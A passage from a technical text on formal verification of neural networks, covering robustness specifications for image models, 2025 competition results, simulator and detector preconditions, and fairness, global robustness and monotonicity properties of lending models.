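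As with ACAS Xu, the verifier receives the negated requirement. With three classes and c = 1, the query is:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and (f₂(x) ≥ f₁(x) or f₃(x) ≥ f₁(x)).

The part in brackets is a disjunction, so it is true if any one of its alternatives is true. A network with 100 classes has 99 alternatives, and the verifier must rule out all of them, usually by computing a lower bound for each margin f_c(x) − f_j(x). If every bound is positive, the property holds. Bounding f_c(x) and f_j(x) separately would ignore the link between them and give looser bounds.

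### Rotation, brightness and blur

The box around an image contains noise patterns that no camera would produce, but it excludes common changes such as small shifts. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, the values along the edge jump from 0 to 1, which puts the shifted image outside the box. A more natural neighbourhood limits the strength of a transformation. Let T(s) be the image produced by applying a transformation of strength s to x₀, for example a rotation by s degrees. The network must give the correct class the highest score on T(s) for every s between −r and r.

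The usual construction places T in front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes s as its input, and x₀ becomes part of its fixed weights. The precondition is then an interval on the single number s.

Brightness is the easiest case. Adding b to every pixel value is a linear layer with one input. The result has to stay between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs per pixel value can enforce this:

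clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

The combined network is still a ReLU network, so existing verifiers accept it. Contrast adds a second input, a, which multiplies the image.

A network can be robust to brightness changes even when the box specification is false. Suppose a network detects an edge when the first of two pixels is brighter than the second, so its margin is p₁ − p₂, and the image is (0.6, 0.5). A brightness change of up to 0.1 shifts both pixels by the same amount, so the margin stays at 0.1. The box of radius 0.1 around the image also contains (0.5, 0.6), where the margin is −0.1, so the box specification is false.

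For blur, the extra layer can mix the original image x₀ with a fixed blurred copy B, as (1 − t)x₀ + tB, which is linear in t. Varying the width of the blur instead would make the layer nonlinear, because the weight of each neighbouring pixel depends on the width through an exponential function.

Rotation is harder still. The pixel at (u, v) in a picture rotated by an angle s takes its value from the point (u cos s + v sin s, −u sin s + v cos s) in the original. That point normally falls between four pixels, so the program averages them with weights that also depend on s. The extra layers therefore contain sines, cosines and products. Some verifiers can bound these functions directly. The alternative is to cut the range of angles into short pieces, compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes within a piece, and pass the resulting boxes to an ordinary verifier. The boxes let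 every pixel vary independently, which was the problem in the two-pixel example, but shorter pieces give smaller boxes.

The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues lists requirements of this sort under semantic invariance. A rendering function makes them more general. Let g turn a description s of a scene into an image, where s might contain the position of a car and the height of the sun. Semantic robustness around a scene s₀ then requires:

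for every s with ‖s − s₀‖ ≤ ε: f(g(s)) gives class c the highest score.

The radius is now measured in metres and degrees instead of pixel values, and two images in the set may differ in every pixel. But the verifier has to analyse g as well as f, and a realistic renderer is a far more complicated program than a rotation.

MetaRoom, a benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues, applies this idea to camera motion inside buildings. Its designers started from dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, calculated how the image changes as the camera moves along or turns about a single axis, and recorded the range of every pixel value. Each of two small networks must give the same label, out of 20, throughout the motion. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries, proving 94 and refuting five. The motions are tiny, though. The examples in the description are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and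 a turn of 0.00025 degrees, both far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot.

### What verifiers proved in 2025

The 2025 competition included several other image benchmarks. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which had the best sound result on nearly all of them.

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 32×32 pixels) | Two residual networks, 2.5 and 3.8 million weights | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
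| TinyImageNet (200 classes, 64×64) | One residual network, 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Two, about 70,000 each | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | One, 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Three binary networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Object detection | One reduced YOLOv2 | 72 | 61 | 0 | 84.7% |

These shares measure the verifier's performance and are only weak evidence of how robust the networks are, because the designers chose difficult queries. For the two residual-network benchmarks, they removed images for which a basic bounding method already gave a proof and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded, which is why α,β-CROWN refuted none of those queries. The 75 that it left undecided may be true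 or false.

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was among the easiest to verify. It has about 2,000 times as many weights as either transformer, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, so the verifier has much less uncertainty to carry through the layers. The transformer queries allow all 3,072 values to change by up to 1/255. Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products are looser than bounds on a ReLU. The designers had already simplified the two transformers by using only two or three layers and three attention heads in each, and by replacing one type of layer with another that is easier to bound.

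The traffic-sign result is the most worrying. The weights in these networks are mostly restricted to −1 and 1 so that they run on cheap hardware, and two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs. The 45 queries cover three images per network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in steps out of 255. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them and left two open. Nine queries use the smallest radius, so in at least seven of those, changing each pixel value by at most 1 was enough to produce a wrong label.

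The object-detection benchmark has a different postcondition, because a detector returns many boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence, even if other boxes report objects that aren't there.

The tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as true, the highest reported share, but these answers weren't all proofs. They gave NNV first place on this benchmark under the main scoring rule. However, α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the same 200 properties, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19. When the organisers recalculated the scores with a small tolerance for rounding errors, NNV received 19 penalties and dropped to last place. Its developers say that one of its methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

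### Memory, and the distance to deployed systems

Bound propagation runs fastest on graphics processors, but their memory is limited. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to relieve this limit by adapting two techniques for training large models on several processors.

One technique splits the weights and intermediate matrices between two processors. On a network with a single very wide hidden layer, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks the program had to use plain intervals for some of the layers, and the errors grew quickly. With six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds were still sound, but they were off by more than 700 units, which made them too loose to prove anything.

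The other technique splits only the storage of the weights and reassembles each layer just before the calculation needs it. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. However, this saving disappeared in complete verification, where α,β-CROWN stores separate ReLU slopes for different output comparisons and for each subproblem it splits off. For one small network for handwritten digits, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights of the larger CIFAR-100 network slightly increased memory use on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore consider splitting the slopes the next step. They proved one property of that network with the weights split, but α,β-CROWN could prove the same property on one processor.

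Deployed vision systems are much larger than the networks in the competition. The smallest model in the original vision transformer paper has 12 layers and 86 million weights, over a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. A colour image from a two-megapixel camera contains six million numbers, about 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR picture. A driving system must also locate many objects at once and follow them over time, whereas most of these benchmarks require one label per picture.

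The benchmark networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones. The two transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary networks have exceeded 95% for years. Part of the gap comes from their size and part from training for robustness. Several of the networks in the table were trained with a verifier's bounds or with attacks on the network. Singh and colleagues note that training with imprecise bounds can reduce accuracy significantly, and that precise bounds can make the training problem too hard to solve well. A proof about such a network doesn't apply to the more accurate one that a company would prefer to deploy.

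### What a ball around a test image leaves out

Even if verifiers could handle any network, a proof of local robustness for every image in a test set would cover only the neighbourhoods of those images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal accident in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If the test set contains no such scene, the proof doesn't cover it, because changing each pixel of a test image by a few steps can't produce it.

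One also cannot run the verifier again on each new image, because the specification requires the correct label, which nobody has supplied at that moment. On the road, a verifier can prove at most that small changes to the image would not change the network's label. A label such as "sky" could therefore be wrong for the original image and all the changed versions.

A robustness proof doesn't show that the network uses sensible evidence. Singh and colleagues describe a method that finds the neurons that a robustness proof mostly depends on and shows which image features they correspond to. In networks with standard training, some of these features made no sense to a person. Proofs for networks trained with a verifier didn't depend on such features, but they also left out some meaningful ones.

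Local robustness is defensible as a minimum requirement, because a network that changes its answer when every pixel value changes by one step is hard to trust. The traffic-sign networks fail this test. But passing it is little evidence that a network recognizes pedestrians in general, so several groups have looked for preconditions that cover more than the images close to one photograph.

### Simulators and generated images

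Developers of driving systems already use simulators to produce training images. A simulator g receives a description s of the scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, and returns an image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to include the simulator in the specification. With S the set of all scenes and Φ the safety requirement, the property is:

for every s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))).

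Since s contains the pedestrians' positions, Φ can, for example, require the car to brake whenever a pedestrian is within ten metres. This property is global because it covers every scene the simulator can produce.

Another suggestion is to divide the network into a perception part p, which recovers the scene from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. For every scene s, with image g(s), the perception part must satisfy ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. If traffic rules change, only the reasoning part needs a new proof.

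Their experiment is very small. The simulator draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black square, and the network must raise an alarm if there is an obstacle in the lower half. They proved that the network never misses an obstacle there for squares of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels. On the largest, one general-purpose solver took about seven minutes and three others ran out of time after an hour. They count 19,650 possible images at this size, few enough to test one by one. However, the constraint they describe allows any combination of black and white pixels, so the proof covers about 560 trillion images, which is too many to test.

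The proof applies to real streets only if the simulated images look real and cover the situations that occur there. The formula includes neither condition, so someone has to establish both by other means. The simulator must also be available as a mathematical expression, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave for future work, and a realistic simulator may have millions of parameters. If two different scenes produce the same image, p returns the same answer for both, so the requirement can hold only if the scenes differ by at most 2ε. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van violates this condition. The specification must therefore leave out whatever the camera cannot see, even though the hidden pedestrian may be the one who matters.

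A network trained to generate images, like the one in the taxiway benchmark, can replace a simulator that would otherwise have to be expressed in logic, because it consists of the same kinds of layers as the classifier. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition uses such a generator for handwritten digits. The generator takes a digit and a few numbers that control how far the digit leans, and the classifier must recognise every version produced by numbers in a small region. Three tools settled all 72 queries, with 65 proofs and seven counterexamples.

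As with the taxiway, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may leave out some forms of slant found in real handwriting. The generator may also produce an ambiguous digit, and a counterexample based on such an image does not show an error in the classifier.

In a third benchmark, one network checks another's output. A generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. Three tools settled all 21 queries, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong about distances on a real road.

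### A learned detector as the precondition

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They had no formula for "the road bends to the right", so they trained a small additional network to detect it.

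The detector doesn't take the image as its input. It uses the values n in one of the last layers of the Audi network, and the Audi network computes its output from the same values. The verifier can therefore ignore all the earlier layers and ask:

is there an n in a set S for which the detector reports a right-hand bend and the output is far to the left?

If the answer is no, the property is proved for every image whose values fall in S. This approach reduces the problem from a network with a very large input to a few layers that existing methods can handle.

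If S contains every value that any combination of pixels might produce, the verifier finds counterexamples that correspond to meaningless images. Cheng and colleagues instead built S from the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data, which came from a section of the German A9 motorway. These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof applies only while n stays within S, so a monitor must check this as the car drives and raise a warning if n leaves S.

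With these assumptions, they proved that the network doesn't suggest steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead there, which is the more likely mistake. They suspect the proof failed because of a limitation of the network, but the method could also be the cause, since S may contain combinations of values that no image produces.

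For some other conditions, they could not build a usable detector. A detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the last layers keeping only the information needed for the output. If so, a precondition about other traffic would have to use an earlier layer, and the verifier would have to handle more of the network.

The proof also assumes that the detector is always right. If it misses a bend, that image falls outside the precondition and the proof doesn't constrain the network's output. Cheng and colleagues propose a statistical version for imperfect detectors. In it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it. When bends are rare, this probability can be high even if the detector misses many of them. If 2% of all images show a right-hand bend and the detector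 misses half of them, γ is 1%, so the guarantee holds with probability 99% even though the proof covers only half of the bends. The share of actual bends that the detector misses would be a more useful figure.

### Activation patterns

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) take the precondition from the network's neurons, without training a detector. An activation pattern is a record of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. They find neurons that are in the same state on most training images of a class, and use the pattern of those neurons as the precondition. The verifier must then prove that every input with this pattern receives the label of that class.

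In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the pattern "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ x₂. These inequalities are linear, so verifiers can work with the set of inputs they define. In a larger network, the pattern usually fixes only some of the neurons, and the verifier has to check both states of the others where bounds aren't enough.

The set isn't tied to a single photograph and can extend much further than a ball around one. However, it may contain noise that produces the right pattern, and it excludes real images of the class that don't produce it. The set also changes when developers retrain the network, so a proof for one version doesn't cover the same inputs as a proof for the next.

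A more serious problem is that the pattern reflects how the network interprets an image, which may differ from what the image contains. If a white truck produces the pattern for "sky" and the network labels it "sky", the image satisfies both the precondition and the postcondition, so the verifier can prove the property without detecting the mistake.

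## Credit models: fairness and robustness as comparisons between inputs

A lending model takes facts about an applicant, such as income and savings, and computes a score. Suppose the bank grants the loan if the score is above zero. One natural requirement is that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. If a is the protected attribute and z is everything else, the requirement reads:

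for all values a, a′ and every z: f(a, z) and f(a′, z) lead to the same decision.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, call this individual fairness. The formula doesn't specify which decision is right, so nobody has to label any applicants, but it also means that no single run can violate the property. Suppose the network refuses a woman with a certain income and savings. A network that refuses everyone treats all applicants alike, and it would produce the same run. To show a violation, one also needs the run for a man with the same income and savings.

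### Two copies of one network

A verifier can check this requirement by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a general version of the method. For a lending model with sex coded as 0 or 1, it works like this:

1. Place two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights.
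2. Put a small layer in front that takes z and passes (0, z) to the first copy and (1, z) to the second. The precondition is then a box of possible values for z, and each point in it stands for a pair of applicants.
3. Add a few layers that turn the two scores s and s′ into one number, m = max(min(s, s′), min(−s, −s′)). This number is negative exactly when one score is above zero and the other is below.
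4. Ask an ordinary verifier to prove that m ≥ 0 for every z in the box.

ReLUs can compute the maximum, because max(s, s′) = s′ + ReLU(s − s′), and the minimum similarly, so the combined network is still a ReLU network. Boetius and Leue show that it satisfies the ordinary output property exactly when the original network satisfies the comparison. Other comparisons, such as monotonicity, need only different layers at the front and the end. An attribute with five values needs five copies of the original network.

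Doubling the network makes the search much larger. A network with 50 ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of active and inactive states, and two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The bounds also get looser if the verifier treats the copies separately.

### Tracking the difference

The earlier example network computes y = 2h₁ − h₂ on the unit square, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If its two copies receive inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, exact bounds on each copy's output still allow a difference of 3.5, because the output ranges from −0.5 to 3.

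A relational verifier also bounds the difference between the copies, layer by layer:

- Each input differs by at most 0.1.
- The constant −0.5 cancels, so the arguments of both ReLUs differ by at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
- A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so h₁ and h₂ also differ by at most 0.2.
- The outputs differ by at most 2·0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The true maximum is 0.4. For individual fairness, the differences start at zero for every input except the protected one, so this method begins with very little uncertainty.

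Some slack remains because most verifiers use linear bounds. When the inputs to a ReLU differ by Δ, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ, so 0 is the lower limit when Δ is positive and the upper limit when Δ is negative. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier tool, RaVeN, that encloses the possible output differences between two straight lines. When Δ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, these lines allow an output difference of 0.1 even at Δ = 0, where the true difference is zero. Their tool, SABRE, removes this slack by treating positive and negative Δ as separate cases. On 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu and traffic signs, it solved more problems in less time than versions that split on the state of a single ReLU. It is still incomplete, because the sign of Δ doesn't determine how much of the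 difference passes through the ReLU.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, build the link between the copies into the inputs. For an input with midpoint c and half-width r, they write the two values as

x = c + (r − ε/2)·e + (ε/2)·e₁

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)·e + (ε/2)·e₂,

where e, e₁ and e₂ each vary between −1 and 1. The shared e moves both values together, while e₁ and e₂ can separate them by at most ε. This also solves a problem with splitting. If a verifier cut the range [0, 1] at 0.5 for both copies, it would never check the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Athavale and colleagues cut the ranges of e, e₁ and e₂ instead, which produces pieces that overlap slightly and together cover every pair.

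### Results for 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan checked individual fairness on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, where people share datasets and models, and the other nine from earlier research. The networks make predictions on three standard datasets: German Credit (whether a person is a good credit risk), Bank Marketing (whether a client will open a term deposit) and Adult Census (whether a person earns more than $50,000).

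They first gave the two-copy query to Z3, a general-purpose solver, with a limit of 30 hours per network. Z3 settled one network out of 25. Their own tool, Fairify, divides the input space into boxes and looks for ReLUs that are always inactive within each box. It removes these, which doesn't change the network's output in that box. On the Bank Marketing networks, this eliminated between 76% and 96% of the neurons on average. Z3 then ran for up to 100 seconds on each box, with a total limit of 30 minutes per network.

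| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Refuted | Undecided | Boxes proved / refuted / undecided | Share of all boxes settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1,120 / 399 / 40 | 37% |
| German Credit, sex | 5 | 4 | 1 | 208 / 228 / 20 | 43% |
| Adult Census, race | 12 | 8 | 4 | 407 / 524 / 74 | 0.5% |

Fairify proved no network fair as a whole. It refuted fairness for 19 networks and left six undecided. With an hour per network and smaller boxes, it refuted fairness for three of those six. It proved fairness on 57% of the boxes it tried, refuted it on 38% and left 4% undecided. On Adult Census, it had time to try only about 1,000 of the 192,000 boxes.

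Of these nearly 2,900 verdicts, 48 apply to a modified network. When Z3 ran out of time on a box, Fairify also removed neurons that had stayed inactive in simulations and looked unimportant, without proving that they were always inactive. Biswas and Rajan suggest that a developer could deploy the reduced network, since the proof applies to that one.

Networks with the same overall verdict can differ greatly in how many boxes contain violations. Fairify settled all 201 boxes for two of the German Credit networks and refuted both, but it found violations in 195 boxes for one network and two for the other. A developer could probably repair the second network or have a human review applicants from those two boxes, while the first needs retraining.

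Some counterexamples also describe unlikely people, such as a pair of 89-year-olds from Adult Census who work 59 hours a week. The precondition sets a separate range for each attribute, so it allows combinations that are rare or even impossible, such as a doctorate with 11 years of schooling. A violation involving such a combination breaks the rule as written, but it may never affect a real applicant.

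Passing the test can also be weak evidence of fairness. Boetius and Leue call a closely related requirement overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network. If a network never receives an applicant's race, its output can't change when race changes, but it may still use the applicant's postcode, which in many cities is a good predictor of race. The two-copy query holds the postcode fixed, so it can't detect this.

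More recent work tries to build fairness in from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) begins with networks that satisfy individual fairness over the entire input space, then trains them in a way that preserves this guarantee. This avoids finding violations in a finished network with no clear way to remove them. Fairify confirmed that the initial networks were fair for every dataset tested.

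### Robustness everywhere

The same two-copy method can express global robustness, the requirement that any two similar applicants get the same decision:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: f(x) and f(x′) give the same label.

If any two similar applicants must get the same decision, the network must give everyone the same decision, because a chain of small steps links any two applicants. A continuous score that produces both decisions breaks this rule where it crosses zero. For example, a bank with an income cutoff of $40,000 approves an applicant who earns $40,001 and rejects one who earns $39,999.

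The same difficulty affects a stricter form of individual fairness that Biswas and Rajan also tested. It also lets the two applicants differ slightly in other attributes, such as by five years of age. A 30-year-old woman must then get the same decision as a 35-year-old man with otherwise identical details, who must get the same decision as a 40-year-old woman, and so on. Age therefore can't affect the decision at all, just as if it were a protected attribute. Biswas and Rajan tried two sets of these relaxed queries on all 25 networks. They refuted the property for 21 networks with one set and 22 with the other, and proved it for none.

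One solution is to limit the change in the score instead of the label, requiring |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever the inputs are within ε of each other. Fukuda and colleagues use this version. A network can satisfy it and still assign both labels, but the guarantee no longer prevents two such inputs from receiving different decisions.

### Agreement only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the requirement on labels but exempt inputs near the boundary. They use the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

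softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. The requirement becomes:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: if the confidence at x is above κ, both inputs get the same label.

With two labels, the confidence is 0.5 at the boundary and grows with the gap between the two scores. A confidence of κ corresponds to a gap of ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 1.1 for κ = 0.75. The requirement is therefore that a gap of 1.1 must not shrink to zero within a distance of ε. An ordinary network can satisfy this.

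To check this, Athavale and colleagues built the two copies in Marabou and replaced softmax by a function made of straight pieces. With two labels, the replacement is almost exact. With n labels, apart from a small error from the straight pieces, it can be off by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

which is 0.17 for three labels and 0.33 for five. To guarantee the property at confidence κ, one has to prove it at κ minus this error.

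Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with at most 50 neurons each. The German Credit network had counterexamples at confidence levels below 0.7 and was robust above 0.75, even for large differences between the inputs. They also proved that its label never depends on sex or age. A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, did much worse on fairness. Marabou found two people who differed in ethnicity and got different labels, and the network was 96.9% confident in one of them. They could prove fairness with respect to ethnicity only above 99.9% confidence, and the proof took almost three hours.

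They report that the other networks were robust for all confidence values above 0.5. This is suspicious for a network with two labels, because every input that isn't exactly on the boundary has a confidence above 0.5. The exemption therefore covers none of those inputs, and the boundary argument applies again. Taken literally, the result means that the labels of the Adult Census and Law School networks don't depend on any numerical input. The Adult Census network's accuracy of 77% is consistent with this, since always answering "no more than $50,000" would be right about 76% of the time. The best Adult Census network in Biswas and Rajan's study reached 85%.

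The requirement is also easy to satisfy without making a network more robust. If a developer divides all the scores by ten, every decision stays the same, but the confidence falls. If it falls below κ for every applicant, the property holds because it no longer applies to anyone. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass this way, and they point to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match how often it is right. Such a specification should therefore come with a separate check that confidence is meaningful and exceeds κ for enough inputs.

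The exemption is also a problem for lending because it excludes many applicants near the boundary from the guarantee, and these are the applicants for whom a small bias can change the outcome. Individual fairness doesn't need the exemption when the two applicants differ only in the protected attribute, because a network can then satisfy the requirement by ignoring that attribute.

Athavale and colleagues (2026) weaken the requirement further, so the labels must agree only if the network is confident about both inputs. This makes sense if a bank sends low-confidence cases to a loan officer, because a low-confidence label then never becomes an automatic decision. For example, with a confidence threshold of 0.75 and ε = 1.5, a network with scores x and 0 is confident in the first label at x = 1.1 and picks the second label with low confidence at x = −0.4. This pair violates the 2024 requirement,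 but the network satisfies the new one because its two confident regions are about 2.2 apart, which is more than ε.

Their tool, TwoSafe, handles larger networks than the 2024 method. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold, among those tested, at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | One input confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
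| Particle classifier from CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same network | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The ACAS Xu proofs took almost two hours at the lowest thresholds and cover only distant, slow intruders, the situation in Property 1. An ε of 0.001 is tiny for inputs that range from −1 to 1. Even so, the 500-ReLU result covers every pair of nearby inputs in 561 dimensions. Other researchers have adapted the 2024 definitions to networks made of logic gates (*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, 2025) and to collections of decision trees (*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, 2025).

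### One change shared by many inputs

Sometimes the same disturbance affects many inputs at once. A credit bureau might revise its formula and shift every applicant's credit rating by the same unknown amount, or a smudge on a lens might add the same pattern to every photograph. For k inputs x₁, …, xₖ, a suitable requirement is:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: at least m of the inputs x₁ + δ, …, xₖ + δ keep their original label.

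This compares k runs of the network, and checking each input separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose rating is above zero, and two applicants have ratings of 0.05 and −0.05. If the same shift applies to both ratings and can be up to 0.1 in either direction, neither decision is robust by itself. The first changes only if the ratings fall by at least 0.05, and the second only if they rise by more than 0.05. No single shift can change both, so at least one decision always stays the same.

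The reduction now uses k copies of the network, but δ is the only free input, so the number of input variables is the same as for one copy. In computer vision, a δ that fools the network on many images is a universal adversarial perturbation. Fukuda and colleagues describe an earlier verifier for this case, RABBit, which uses branch and bound but splits on individual ReLUs rather than on the differences between copies.

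### Demographic parity

Many people who ask whether a lending model is fair want to know whether it approves similar shares of men and women. This is demographic parity, a form of group fairness. With A for the applicant's group and a tolerance t, it requires:

| P(approve given A = 0) − P(approve given A = 1) | ≤ t.

No fixed number of applicant pairs can violate demographic parity, because the formula concerns how often each decision occurs. It also depends on the population as well as the network. Suppose a network approves everyone with an income above $40,000 and ignores sex, so it satisfies individual fairness. If 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants earn more than that, the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. In a population where men and women have the same distribution of incomes, the same network satisfies demographic parity.

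A network can also approve two groups at equal rates while violating individual fairness. Suppose half the men and half the women have high incomes, and a network approves only men with high incomes and women with low incomes. It approves 50% of each group, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if their sex were different. Biswas and Rajan cite this kind of case, in which two groups suffer equal discrimination, as a reason to prefer individual fairness for verification.

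To prove demographic parity, a verifier therefore needs a probability distribution over the inputs for each group, including the links between attributes such as income and age. It can then use the same boxes as before. Suppose it proves that the network approves everyone in boxes that contain 45% of the men and refuses everyone in boxes that contain another 50%, leaving 5% undecided. The approval rate for men is then between 45% and 50%. If the same calculation gives 30% to 36% for women, the gap is at least nine percentage points, which refutes parity with a tolerance of five points. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows these ranges.

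The result depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is, and nobody knows the true one. A bank can estimate it from past applicants, but with that data it could simply run the network on those applicants and count the approvals. With 500 people in each group, this estimates the gap in approval rates to within about six percentage points, and with 10,000 to within about one and a half. Sampling works much better here than for individual fairness, because a rare counterexample barely changes an average. Neither method protects against a change in who applies. If the bank starts advertising in a new region, a network that satisfied demographic parity last year may violate it this year, even with the same weights.

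## An income model that must not decrease: constraints on the sign of the gradient

A bank may want a lending model to do more than treat men and women equally. If two applicants differ only in income, the higher earner should not get the lower score. A model that meets this requirement is monotone in income. A network trained on past loans can violate it, for example in a range of incomes with so few past applicants that the training mostly fitted noise.

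### Comparing two incomes, or checking a slope

Let X be the set of applicants that the rule covers and xᵢ the applicant's income. As a comparison, the requirement is:

for all x and x′ in X that differ only in feature i, with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A verifier can check this with two copies of the network, as it does for individual fairness. But the requirement also has a form that needs only one copy:

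∂f/∂xᵢ (x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

This is a gradient property, a condition on the slope of the score. Singh and colleagues give both forms and prefer the gradient form, partly because it extends easily to many features. One calculation can produce the derivatives for all of them.

With several monotone features, such as income and savings, it isn't enough to vary each one separately around a single applicant. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, show this with a network trained on COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending. Its risk score should rise with four counts of past offences. For one person in the data, the score behaved correctly when any one count varied alone, but they found a violation when several counts varied together. A small function with the same fault is

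f(a, b) = a + b − 3·min(a, b).

Starting from (0, 0), raising a alone or b alone raises the output, but at (1, 1) the output is −1. The gradient form detects the fault if it covers the whole square, because the slope in a is −2 wherever a is smaller than b.

### Why the two forms agree on a box

Suppose f is a ReLU network, X is a box and the slope in xᵢ is never negative. Take two inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature i, with x′ᵢ the larger value. The straight line between them stays inside the box. Let g(t) be the network's output at the point on this line where feature i equals t. Then

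f(x′) − f(x) = ∫ g′(t) dt, with t running from xᵢ to x′ᵢ.

The line passes through finitely many regions in which the network is linear. The integral is therefore a sum with one term for each stretch of the line within a region, equal to the slope on that stretch times its length. No slope is negative, so the sum is not negative either, and f(x) ≤ f(x′).

g may have no derivative where the line crosses from one region to the next. There are finitely many such points, and f doesn't jump at any of them, so they add nothing to the integral. The line might also run along the boundary between two regions, where f may have no gradient. The linear formulas on the two sides agree on the boundary, so they have the same slope along it, and the sum can use either.

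For the converse, suppose the slope in xᵢ is negative somewhere inside a region. The network is linear there, so a small increase in xᵢ lowers the output, which violates the comparison. The two forms are therefore equivalent, and checking the slopes inside the regions is enough.

The argument relies on two assumptions. First, the function must be continuous, because a function that steps from 1 down to 0 decreases even though its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The gradient form is therefore useless for networks with step functions as activations. Second, the line segment between the two inputs must stay in X. If the rule covered only incomes below $50,000 and above $100,000, the score could rise within both ranges but fall between them.

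### Features that come in whole numbers

Many facts about applicants are counts or categories. Suppose a feature is 1 if the applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise, and the network computes

f(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75).

The score is 0 without a home and 1 with one, so the comparison holds. But the slope is −2 between 0.75 and 1, so a verifier that checks the gradient form reports a violation at a point such as x = 0.9, a value that no applicant has. For features that take only whole-number values, a proof of the gradient form still implies the comparison, but the comparison may hold even when the verifier finds a counterexample. Someone has to check by evaluating the network at the neighbouring whole numbers.

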